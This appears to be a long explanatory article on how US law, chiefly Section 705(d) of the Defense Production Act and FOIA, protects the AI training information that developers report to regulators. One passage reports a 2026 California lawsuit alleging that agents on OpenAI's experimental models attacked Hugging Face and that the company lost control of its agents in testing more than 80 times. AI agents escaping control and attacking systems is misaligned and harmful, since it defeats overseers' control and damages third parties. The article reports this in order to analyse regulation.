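# Confidentiality protections for AI training information reported to governments

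## What AI developers report to governments, and how a report can reach others

Confidentiality protections for AI training information are the legal rules that limit what a government body may do with the information AI developers report to it about how they build, test and secure their models. Such reporting is recent. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the US Commerce Department to collect these reports from companies building the most powerful models, and the European Union and several US states have since passed their own reporting requirements. The confidentiality rules come from several laws. Some are much older than the AI industry, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the US government surveys and directs industry for national defence, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal agency records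 unless one of nine exemptions applies. Legislators wrote others with AI in mind, such as the confidentiality article of the EU AI Act.

A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text and other data on a computing cluster, which is a large set of chips networked to work as one machine. Training compute is the total number of these operations, and engineers usually write it as a power of ten. Training sets the values of the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone who copies the weights has for most purposes copied the model. A submitter is a company that gives information to a government body, and a requester is a person or organisation that asks the body to release a record.

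### What regulators ask for, and what is already public

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs industry surveys and export controls, proposed unusually detailed reporting requirements for AI companies (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover how the company protects the training process physically and digitally, who owns and holds the model weights and how they guard them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Those tests include checks of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, finds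 software vulnerabilities or can copy itself. The executive order behind the proposal also required companies to report where their clusters are.

State laws in the US have since added reports of serious safety incidents, and the EU AI Act adds technical documentation for regulators.

How much of this would be news to anyone? Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Their indicators include whether a company discloses security and misuse incidents, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) gives a newer reading on incident reporting. Set against the regulators' list, the two give this picture:

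| Information | What developers publish |
|---|---|
| Compute of the final training run | IBM and Writer publish it; the other 11 do not |
| Size of the training data | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer publish it |
| Clusters | 9 of 13 name their compute provider; the index does not score location |
| Future plans | 9 of 13 publish a roadmap of coming models, features or products, which is not a schedule of training runs |
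| Security of model weights | 8 of 13 describe their measures against theft |
| Results of risk tests | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish them at release |
| Incidents | Partnership on AI found moderate progress among leading companies and limited progress elsewhere |

AI developers are disclosing less. Their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop reflects new indicators and new companies, but seven of the nine developers that Wan and colleagues scored in both years received lower scores in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive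 systems.

According to Wan and colleagues, the developers that publish least about compute are those whose models outside researchers believe used the most. IBM and Writer publish everything the index looks for on compute, but they are not the companies that a very high reporting threshold is meant to cover. A mandatory report from a frontier developer would therefore mostly contain facts that the company has chosen to keep from the public, and the value of the legal protection depends on that.

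### Why a single number can be sensitive

A figure for training compute, such as 10^26 operations, reveals little on its own beyond the scale of a project. Developers may still want to keep it confidential, because simple arithmetic relates the quantities in a training run, and someone who knows some of them could calculate others.

Take a run of 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. At peak speed it would take

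10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No real cluster sustains its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation the run takes 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. A rival who learned the size of the run, the cluster and the starting date could estimate when training would end and make a fair guess at the season of release. The same method can estimate the size of a run from the chip time it used. Meta did not publish the training compute of its Llama 4 models, but it reported that pre-training took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each chip has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the total is about 10^25 operations.

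A second relation links compute to the design of the model. For dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, engineers use the approximation

C = 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations, and the backward pass that corrects the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. With C = 10^26 and N = 10^12,

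D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13,

or about 17 trillion tokens. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third.

Companies have published both their training compute and the size of their training corpus. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6 × 10^23 operations and 1.2 trillion tokens. If the model was dense and went through the corpus once, it had about 83 billion parameters. The estimate would change if the model activated only some of its parameters for each token or went through the corpus more than once. By 2025 AI21 Labs had stopped publishing both numbers.

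The ratio between D and N is useful to a competitor because it shows how a developer split its budget between a larger model and more data, which companies otherwise work out through expensive experiments. Google gave roughly this reason when it declined to tell Wan and colleagues its training compute. It wrote that, combined with the parameter count, the architecture and the summary of training data, "specific numbers could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach".

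Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can estimate compute independently, so it is not much of a secret. The research group Epoch AI specialises in such estimates. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the group's map of AI chip imports by country and its study of one of China's largest data centres. But outside estimates also make the remaining secrets easier to work out. If a rival already has a rough value for compute (C), a leaked parameter count is enough to give a rough value for the amount of training data (D).

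### Trade secrets and confidential commercial information

The law sorts business information into two overlapping classes, and a company's rights can depend on which one a document falls into.

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A good example would be a developer's recipe for its training data, which covers the sources it uses, their proportions and order, and how it filters them. Competitors would gain from having the recipe but cannot work it out from the finished model, and the developer restricts it to a few staff.

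Confidential commercial information is business information that a submitter customarily keeps private. The category is broader than trade secrets and includes nearly all of them, along with facts that are not techniques, such as the price a developer pays a cloud company for next quarter's chips. For that price to qualify, the developer only has to show that it does not normally disclose such figures. It does not have to prove that the price is valuable because it is secret.

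Training compute is a weak candidate for trade secret protection, because outsiders can estimate it from public evidence and a trade secret must be "not generally known". Google nonetheless describes publishing it as a risk to trade secrets. Training compute fits more easily into the wider class, but the same kind of number may be confidential in one company's report and not in another's, because a company's own practice matters a great deal. IBM could hardly claim to keep its training compute private, since it publishes the figure. Anthropic could make that claim, since it gave the index team a standard refusal on 27 of the 100 indicators, on the ground that the information is proprietary.

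### Four ways out

A report can leave the office that received it through a public records request, onward disclosure, use against the company that filed it, theft, or accident.

When someone makes a public records request, the government body must release a copy of the record unless the law lets it refuse. Under FOIA, the requester may be a journalist, a campaign group or a competitor's lawyer. Blacking out company names will not always hide whose information it is. BIS estimated the number of companies above its proposed thresholds at between zero and 15, and in a group that small, a reader who knows the industry could often tell which company an anonymous figure came from.

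Onward disclosure is the passing of reported information from the body that received it to another agency, a legislature or a court. It can be routine. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS carries out its industry surveys at the request of other parts of government, including the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. A submitter that believes it is reporting to one office may therefore be supplying several, and it needs to check whether the secrecy rule that bound the first recipient also binds the next.

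A regulator can also use what a developer reports to bring a case against it, without first sharing the information outside the office. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported such a suit on 16 November 2026. The suit concerns a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by agents running on OpenAI's experimental models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It cites OpenAI's own admission to the Attorney General's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, and the office had served subpoenas on OpenAI, so this is not simply a case of a routine safety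 filing being used against the company that made it. But information OpenAI gave a regulator did end up in a public lawsuit. A rule that forbids an office to publish a report does not necessarily forbid it to act on what the report contains.

Reported information can also reach others without legal authority, through theft or accident. A foreign intelligence service may break into the agency's systems, an employee may leak a file, or an official may release a document whose redacted passages are still legible. In its Federal Register notice, BIS advised companies commenting on the proposal to scan a paper copy of their redacted comments, because redactions applied to a digital file can fail. BIS also called the information in the planned reports "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it, yet provided for companies to send their quarterly notices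 by email. Keeping several developers' plans in one government archive makes a break-in more damaging, because a thief could take them all without having to attack each developer.

### Secrecy and openness

The first argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit will have its lawyers write it, and the regulator will learn less. There is some evidence that developers think this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge to share a dangerous model's characteristics and test results with governments "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures". The same study marks the pledge down for soft phrases like "may" and "aim to", so a promise of secrecy does not guarantee a full report. Compulsion does not guarantee one either. The California Attorney General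 accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas largely with redacted correspondence and material that was already public. The argument from competition rests on the arithmetic above, and on the unfairness of making a company pay for research and then give the results to its rivals. I think security is a stronger ground than either, because a leak would harm people outside the company. A thief could use the address of a cluster and an exact account of how its owner guards the weights, and a detailed report of a biological weapons test may help someone trying to build such a weapon.

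The case for openness is that people outside government also need this information and often notice harms first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the tobacco and oil industries as precedents. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt, and ExxonMobil kept describing global warming projections as speculative although its own scientists had modelled warming well. The report argues that journalists, academics and civil society often identify technological harms before officials do, and that policy should therefore often favour public disclosure, though it accepts that a government agency or an accredited auditor is sometimes the right audience. Partnership on AI worries that new laws and voluntary commitments are making disclosure private, which prevents it from earning public trust. The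 historical cases are persuasive support for publishing findings of harm, but much weaker support for publishing the location of a cluster or the token count of an unfinished model. If reports separated findings of harm from technical details, a regulator could publish the former and keep the latter confidential. But a red-team report on biological weapons contains both findings that the public has an interest in and methods that a malicious reader would want, frequently on the same page.

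## The Defense Production Act and the 2024 Commerce reporting rule

In its 2024 proposal, BIS promised AI companies that it would keep their reports confidential under Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act of 1950. This one-sentence provision protects submitters strongly against deliberate publication but only weakly against careless disclosure. It is also in the part of the Act that expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

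### What triggers the protection, and what it forbids

Section 705 gives the government very broad power to collect information. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the President may use a regulation, a subpoena or any other means to obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. The President may also inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. Since 2003, the text has expressly allowed the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

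Section 705(d) covers only information the government obtains under section 705. A developer that gives test results to another federal office under a voluntary agreement, outside the Act, has to rely on other laws to keep them confidential.

Information becomes confidential if the President deems it confidential or if the company that furnishes it asks for confidential treatment. The company does not have to give a reason or meet the test for a trade secret or for confidential commercial information. Even IBM, which publishes its training compute, would only have to ask for confidential treatment.

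Nobody may then publish or disclose the information. The ban has no end date and is not limited to named officials, so on its face it also binds a contractor who handles the files. But it does not stop the government from using what it has learned. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's note to its clients, predicted that BIS would use AI reports to decide whether it needed further licensing controls. A company's confidential answers could therefore contribute to a new restriction on its business without anyone violating Section 705(d).

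The one exception applies when the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defence. Other public interests, such as protecting consumers, do not count. In practice the government still has considerable discretion, because the Act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military programmes. Section 705(d) also does not require the government to warn the company, hear its objections or publish the determination.

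The President also does not have to make the determination personally. A 2012 executive order delegated the decision to several agencies, including the Commerce Department, and the Secretary of Commerce delegated it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS (BIS, Federal Register, 2015). The official in charge of collecting the reports can therefore also release them. If a red-team report showed that a new model could find serious flaws in power station software, the Under Secretary could reasonably decide that warning the operators serves the national defence, and the developer might first hear of the disclosure from an operator.

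Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An official who emails a report to the wrong address by mistake therefore commits no crime under Section 705(d), and neither does an agency that secures its archive badly. The clause provides no compensation for the company. Enforcement would also depend on the Justice Department, because the Act gives the Attorney General control of all litigation arising under it.

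The maximum penalty for disclosure is the same as for a company that wilfully refuses to answer. The list of amendments in the U.S. Code shows no change to the fine for disclosure since 1950, although prices have risen more than tenfold. The fine is trivial next to the value of a frontier developer's training plans, so the deterrent is the possible prison term.

### How BIS applies it to surveys

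BIS and its predecessors have run compulsory industry surveys since the mid-1980s. In 2015 BIS set out its procedures for them in 15 CFR part 702. Under section 702.3, BIS deems everything that a company submits in response to a survey confidential. The company may also request confidential treatment itself. BIS acknowledged that such a request would usually be redundant, but it kept the option because the statute provides for both a government determination and a company request.

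The automatic rule is most useful to companies that did not fill in the survey themselves. A respondent must answer even if it has signed a non-disclosure agreement with a customer, and BIS treats an answer as inadequate if it gives a total where the question asked for specifics. A cloud company could therefore have to report how much computing capacity a particular AI developer has rented. Under the statute, only the company that furnishes the information can request confidential treatment, so the developer cannot. Its plans are still protected because BIS deems every answer confidential.

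BIS defined "confidential" by reference to Section 705(d) to distinguish it from the classification of national security secrets. The definition was still in force in mid-2026, according to eCFR's *§ 702.6 Definitions*. Classified documents require security clearances and approved computer networks. Section 705(d) requires neither, so a report on how a developer guards its model weights could be legally confidential and still be stored on an ordinary office system.

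### Sharing within the government

The current text does not directly address whether an agency "discloses" a report by passing it to another agency, but a paragraph that once appeared beside it offers a clue.

In 1953 Congress added a paragraph to the Defense Production Act giving special protection to the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, which had controlled prices during the Korean War. The paragraph barred disclosure of those records "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed the paragraph in 1992.

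The old paragraph supports an argument that one agency may lawfully pass the information it collects to another. The two rules were both in force for nearly four decades, and only one of them mentioned other agencies. Courts generally assume that Congress adds words to a provision for a reason, and the mention of other agencies would have had little purpose if the general ban already covered transfers within the government. On this reading, BIS could share survey answers both before and after 1992.

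However, the old paragraph used "disclosed" for a transfer between agencies, which suggests that the word can cover such transfers by itself. Congress may have spelled this out in the special paragraph only because it was also writing exceptions. But the general ban has no such exceptions. Read this way, it would stop BIS from showing a false survey response even to the prosecutors who enforce the Act, and Congress is unlikely to have wanted that.

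The deletion proves very little. The Office of Price Stabilization had been gone for decades by 1992, and the same law corrected the spelling of "subpena" in the section, so Congress was probably clearing out obsolete text. One can conclude only that the present law neither expressly bars nor expressly permits sharing between agencies.

BIS's survey practice implies some sharing, since BIS works with the agency that requested a study to choose whom to survey. The 2023 executive order on AI directed companies to provide information to the federal government, not to BIS alone. A developer answering a BIS survey would have been wise to assume that BIS would share at least the findings with other agencies.

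### From the executive order to the survey

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained two reporting duties. The first covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register notice describes these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or can easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The second required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

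BIS began with a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The White House announced that month that Commerce had started to require reports, but lawyers who followed the subject closely did not know what form the collection had taken until September, when BIS described the survey in its proposed rule. Mayer Brown then inferred that the announcement had probably referred to the survey.

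To use the Defense Production Act, BIS had to connect AI development to national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were already building AI models into their products and would soon depend on the most capable ones. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable and how well their owners protected them from manipulation. It also needed to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use similar models to make weapons.

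This reasoning is persuasive for a count of developers and their computing capacity, which is close to what industrial surveys have always measured, but less so for a company's complete red-team results. BIS justified asking for those results by arguing that the government must know about dangerous capabilities to decide whether to invest in countermeasures. Whether the Act authorizes the questions also affects confidentiality, because section 705(d) protects information obtained under section 705. If a court ruled that some of the questions went beyond the Act, the answers might lose that protection.

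### The rule of September 2024

The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have added section 702.7, giving companies a standing duty to report without first receiving a survey. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) pointed out that nobody had to report under part 702 until BIS issued a survey. BIS had described its surveys in 2015 as "one-time exercises".

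The AGORA database of AI laws and policies holds the full text of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposed section would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres were included. They would all have had to report any current or planned training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, with operations counted as in C = 6ND. Clusters counted only if their machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The networking threshold separates clusters that can train one large model from data centres whose machines mostly work on unrelated jobs. The executive order had set this threshold at 100 gigabits per second,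 so the proposal would have covered fewer clusters.

The procedure would have run as follows:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company emails BIS its current activities and its plans for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Company answers the questions BIS sends in reply | 30 days |
| Company corrects an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days |
| Company answers requests for clarification | 7 days |
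| Company with nothing more to report confirms this | Each quarter, for seven quarters |

Each quarterly notice covered the next six months, so most planned training runs would have appeared in at least two notices. BIS would therefore have learned of a developer's delays as well as its plans. A competitor or foreign intelligence service would learn a good deal from the full series of notices, and more than from any single one.

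The proposal also left a small gap in confidentiality protection. BIS promised in the Federal Register notice that all information submitted under the rule would be protected by 15 CFR 702.3 and Section 705(d). But 15 CFR 702.3 covers information submitted "in response to a survey", and a company would have sent its quarterly notice before BIS asked it anything. The proposed section 702.7 had no confidentiality clause. BIS could have replied that part 702 defines a survey to include any "other request for information", and that a standing requirement to report is such a request. That is probably the better reading, but a careful company would still have added a line to its email requesting confidential treatment. BIS had called such requests redundant in 2015, but under the statute a request is enough to secure protection.

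### Why totals can give companies away

Agencies often protect the companies they survey by publishing only totals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells respondents to another of its compulsory surveys that it will use their forecasts for "aggregate, statistical purposes". Publishing only totals works well for an industry with hundreds of suppliers but badly for frontier AI, where BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the reporting thresholds.

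If two companies report planned training runs and BIS publishes the total, 5 × 10^26 operations, the company that reported 2 × 10^26 can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival reported 3 × 10^26. If only one company responds, the total is that company's figure. More respondents make individual figures harder to work out, but comparing totals over time can make it easier again. If four companies report 8 × 10^26 in April and five report 11 × 10^26 in July, and the first four have not changed their plans, the newcomer's run is 3 × 10^26. Anyone who has heard which laboratory has just finished a large cluster can identify the newcomer.

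Even the number of respondents is informative. According to Mayer Brown, BIS noted in 2024 that the compute threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. A rise from zero respondents to one would have shown publicly that an American developer was about to train at a new scale.

One large respondent can also dominate a total. If a single developer accounts for 90% of the reported cluster capacity, the published total is only about 11% higher than that developer's own capacity, which is closer than many outside estimates. Rounding the figures, combining several quarters or publishing less often would reduce the risk but make the statistics less useful to the public. Section 705(d) contains no rule for deciding when a total discloses individual companies' information, so BIS would have had to make that judgement for totals covering very few companies.

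### What commenters said about storage

BIS asked for advice on storing this "extremely sensitive" information. The request was reasonable because hackers had broken into Commerce Department email accounts the year before. The comment period for docket BIS-2024-0047 closed on 11 October 2024.

Trade associations mostly welcomed the promise of confidentiality and asked BIS to be specific about security. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an association of computer and communications companies, asked that the rule set out the security protocols BIS would use. This request is sensible because section 705(d) punishes only wilful disclosure, so a written security standard would add protection that the statute lacks. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024), from the software industry, similarly asked for more clarity about safeguards and for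 a volume of information that BIS could manage.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the burden of quarterly reports and proposed annual ones. Annual reporting would also put fewer copies of a company's plans in government files. But AI developers can plan and finish a training run within a year, so BIS might learn about a run only after the model was already in use.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the reporting requirements and recommended a tiered system of confidentiality in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC*. Tiers would suit this material because some items in a report would be much more dangerous to leak than others. Any official who needs to know could learn that a company has filed on time, while only a handful of people could see a cluster's address and the details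 of its defences.

In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Chaudhry (2024) recommended more extensive quarterly reports, a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report to the government. Under Section 705(d), an employee who used this channel would be the person furnishing the information, and could therefore request confidential treatment without the employer's consent or knowledge.

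None of these suggestions removes the risk of gathering several companies' secrets in one place. Section 705 of the Act offers a partial alternative because it lets the government inspect records on a company's own premises. BIS could have collected compute figures by email and sent officials to read the most sensitive documents, such as accounts of how a company guards its weights, without keeping copies. This would have required more staff and made companies harder to compare, but it would have been practical with so few respondents.

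### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. BIS never finalized the rule, so no company ever had to send the quarterly notices. AGORA still lists the rule as a proposal.

The revocation ended the presidential instruction to collect AI reports but did not change BIS's underlying powers. The proposed rule had relied on the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation order as well as Executive Order 14110, and part 702 remains in force. BIS could still send AI developers another compulsory survey without reviving the quarterly rule, provided the Act has not lapsed.

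The January 2024 survey covered much the same subjects as the proposed rule. In the Federal Register notice, BIS refers to companies that had already submitted complete information but does not name them. There appears to be no public account of whether BIS kept the survey answers after the revocation, shared them or destroyed them.

The revocation of the order should make no legal difference to the confidentiality of the survey answers, because BIS obtained them under section 705 and section 705(d) protects information obtained that way. Neither the statute nor 15 CFR 702.3 requires BIS to delete or return the answers after a set period. Some of the material, such as training plans from early 2024, will already be out of date. But a cluster stays at the same address for years, and a description of its security may remain useful to a thief until the owner changes the arrangements.

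### An Act that keeps expiring

The U.S. Code's *§ 4564. Termination of chapter* ends almost all of the Defense Production Act on a fixed date. It exempts only four sections, one of which covers the review of foreign takeovers. Section 705, which contains both the power to demand information and the duty to keep it confidential, is not exempt, so both expire on that date.

Congress has renewed provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, though not always on time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing lists at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in the autumn of 2025. The amendment history in the U.S. Code suggests others, including one of nearly eight months in 1992.

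The recent extensions have been short:

| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 115-232 | 13 August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Public Law 119-37 | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Public Law 119-60 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The first gap in this sequence ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when the President signed an extension into law (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025; Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). The annual defence law then extended the Act to the end of September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, updated 2026).

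Congress appears to have extended the Defense Production Act from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a bill text dated 2 August, makes that change. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the stopgap funding law by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, that the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and that it became law the next day. The version in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* still had a division of authorising extensions when it reached the House. The clause extending the Act could have changed before the bill became law, but President Trump's later use of the Act, which Jeyaretnam (2026) reported on 23 October in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, suggests that it did not.

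Section 705 therefore almost certainly did not lapse at the start of October and was still in force in early December 2026. It would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

### Do old reports stay secret during a lapse?

Once section 705 has expired, it is fairly clear that BIS has at best a doubtful right to demand new information, and that a company that volunteers it cannot count on section 705(d). The effect on information that BIS already holds is less clear, for example if an official leaks a company's answers to the January 2024 survey.

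If the official leaked them in September 2025, the lapse that began in October would not prevent a prosecution. Under a savings clause in section 706 of the Act, also printed with the U.S. Code text of section 705, the end of the Act's authority does not bar prosecution for an offence committed before the termination date, even if the prosecution starts later.

If the leak instead happened on 20 October 2025, in the middle of the gap, it would be a new offence, whereas the savings clause preserves old ones. A prosecutor would have to argue that the ban on disclosure remained in force after the rest of the section terminated, and defendants in criminal cases usually get the benefit of such doubts. The company has a somewhat better argument in a civil case, because the clause also preserves any "right" that arose before termination. It could argue that its right to confidentiality arose in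 2024, when it handed over the information. But Section 705(d) imposes a duty on others and does not expressly give the submitter a right.

Another possible basis is the termination section, 50 U.S.C. 4564. It preserves the carrying out of any contract, guarantee, "commitment or other obligation" made under the Act before it ended. BIS's survey letters describe how it will treat the answers, and a company could reasonably call that a commitment. But the rest of the passage deals with loans, payments and winding up financial arrangements in an orderly way. A court might well decide that Congress was protecting lenders and contractors and had not thought about survey data.

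Section 705 gives the President the power to obtain information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. The two extra years would have no effect if the whole section expired with the Act, and Congress is unlikely to have wanted the government to keep collecting companies' secrets with no duty to protect them. This supports the view that section 705, including its confidentiality clause, survives for a time. However, the termination section lists its exceptions by number, and section 705 is not among them.

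The savings clause has the same problem, because section 706 is not on the list either. On a literal reading, the clause would expire just when it was first needed. Courts try to avoid readings that make a provision pointless, so they have good reason to let both provisions operate after the expiry date.

Congress can only partly repair a gap afterwards. The extensions of August 1991 and October 1992 both took effect from the earlier expiry dates, so they legally covered months that had already passed. But the Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal punishment, so a later extension cannot criminalize a leak that was not a crime when it happened.

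A court would probably hold that BIS must keep earlier reports secret while the Act has lapsed, but a company should not expect a successful prosecution of someone who leaks them in that period. Some other protections do not depend on the Act's expiry date, including FOIA Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret, and BIS may not be able to rely on Section 705(d) as that statute during a lapse.

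### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the temporary provisions to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. Matching language also reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, apparently as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill.

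The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for wilful disclosure and for companies that refuse to answer. Given inflation since 1950, this would roughly restore the original deterrent. The maximum prison term would stay at one year, and an accidental leak would still carry no penalty.

Other changes would limit what the government can ask for. The President could demand information that is "necessary" for administering the Act, but no longer information that is merely "appropriate, in his discretion". For industry studies, the information would have to be essential. A developer that received another AI survey would have better grounds to challenge a question about its complete red-team records, for example, but would have to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington. These limits may do more for confidentiality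 than the higher fine, because BIS would hold less information that could leak.

The bill would renumber section 705 as section 305 but would not add it to the provisions that never expire. If Congress passed the bill and then missed the 2031 deadline, companies would face the same uncertainty about their old reports as they did in autumn 2025. Congress could make the confidentiality clause permanent by adding one number to the list of exceptions, and could still let the power to demand information expire.

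## A freedom-of-information request for a company's training report

Section 705(d) governs what officials may publish on their own initiative. When someone requests a record under FOIA, however, BIS must release it unless it can show that one of the nine exemptions applies. No court appears to have ruled on a request for an AI developer's compute filing. But judges have ruled on requests for drug approval files, refinery names, beef emissions data and the staffing of security firms, and those rulings allow a reasonable guess about how a court would decide such a case.

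Suppose that in December 2026 a journalist in San Francisco asks BIS for everything one frontier developer sent in response to the January 2024 survey. Suppose its answers include the total compute of the company's largest training run, the address of its main cluster and the results of its red-team tests. BIS's reply may also reveal that the company responded to the survey at all.

### From the letter to the lawsuit

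The journalist doesn't need a lawyer or a reason for the request, and the letter only has to describe the records well enough for an official to find them. For example, Kocieniewski (2023), a Bloomberg reporter, wrote to the Commerce Department about its part in a yearly firearms exhibition and just listed the kinds of document wanted, such as audits and cost assessments, and the years they should cover. An agency has 20 working days to answer. If BIS refuses, the journalist can appeal within the Commerce Department and then go to court. If BIS misses the deadline, the journalist can generally sue at once.

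BIS might first offer the journalist aggregated data. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2024 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2024), BIS routinely directs requesters to aggregated reports on export licences. A similar report on AI survey answers would not settle the dispute, because the journalist wants one company's figures.

A lawsuit over a freedom-of-information request can take years. Law.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) reproduces a court opinion of 24 August 2026 on a request that an environmental organisation made in July 2023. After the organisation filed its opening brief, the government found about 215 more pages that it should have considered, and later another 58. A frontier developer's training plans could be obsolete by the time a judge ruled on their release.

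The journalist may sue in Washington or at home in San Francisco. The choice matters because courts in the two places have read Exemption 4 differently.

### Exemption 3 and the missing precedent

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret, but not every secrecy clause qualifies. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the statute must leave officials no discretion about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matter. Since 2009 Congress has also required any new secrecy statute to cite Exemption 3 expressly. This rule does not affect Section 705(d), which dates from 1950. However, H.R. 7688 would amend and renumber the clause, and unless the final text cites Exemption 3, a requester could argue that the amended clause is new and breaks the 2009 rule. The argument is weak, since changing a fine and a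 section number hardly re-enacts the rest of the clause, but a short citation to Exemption 3 would remove it.

Section 705(d) cannot meet the first condition, because the President may release the information if withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. BIS would have to rely on the second. It could argue that the clause covers only information gathered under one section of one Act, and that officials may release it for only one reason. The journalist would answer that the clause does not specify any type of information. It covers a cluster's address as well as the price of screws, provided that an official deems the information confidential or a company requests confidentiality.

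The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, judges such clauses by looking for signs that Congress saw a danger in releasing particular data and gave officials a formula for recognising it. This test comes from *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978), which is a bad precedent for BIS. The export-control clause in that case had nearly the same wording as Section 705(d). The clause protected whatever an official deemed confidential or a submitter asked to keep confidential, unless the head of the agency found secrecy contrary to the national interest. The court held that it did not qualify under Exemption 3. Congress then wrote a more specific clause about export licence applications, which several appeals courts have accepted. BIS could still argue that "national defence" is a tighter standard than "national interest", but the Defense Production Act defines national defence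 so broadly that the difference is small.

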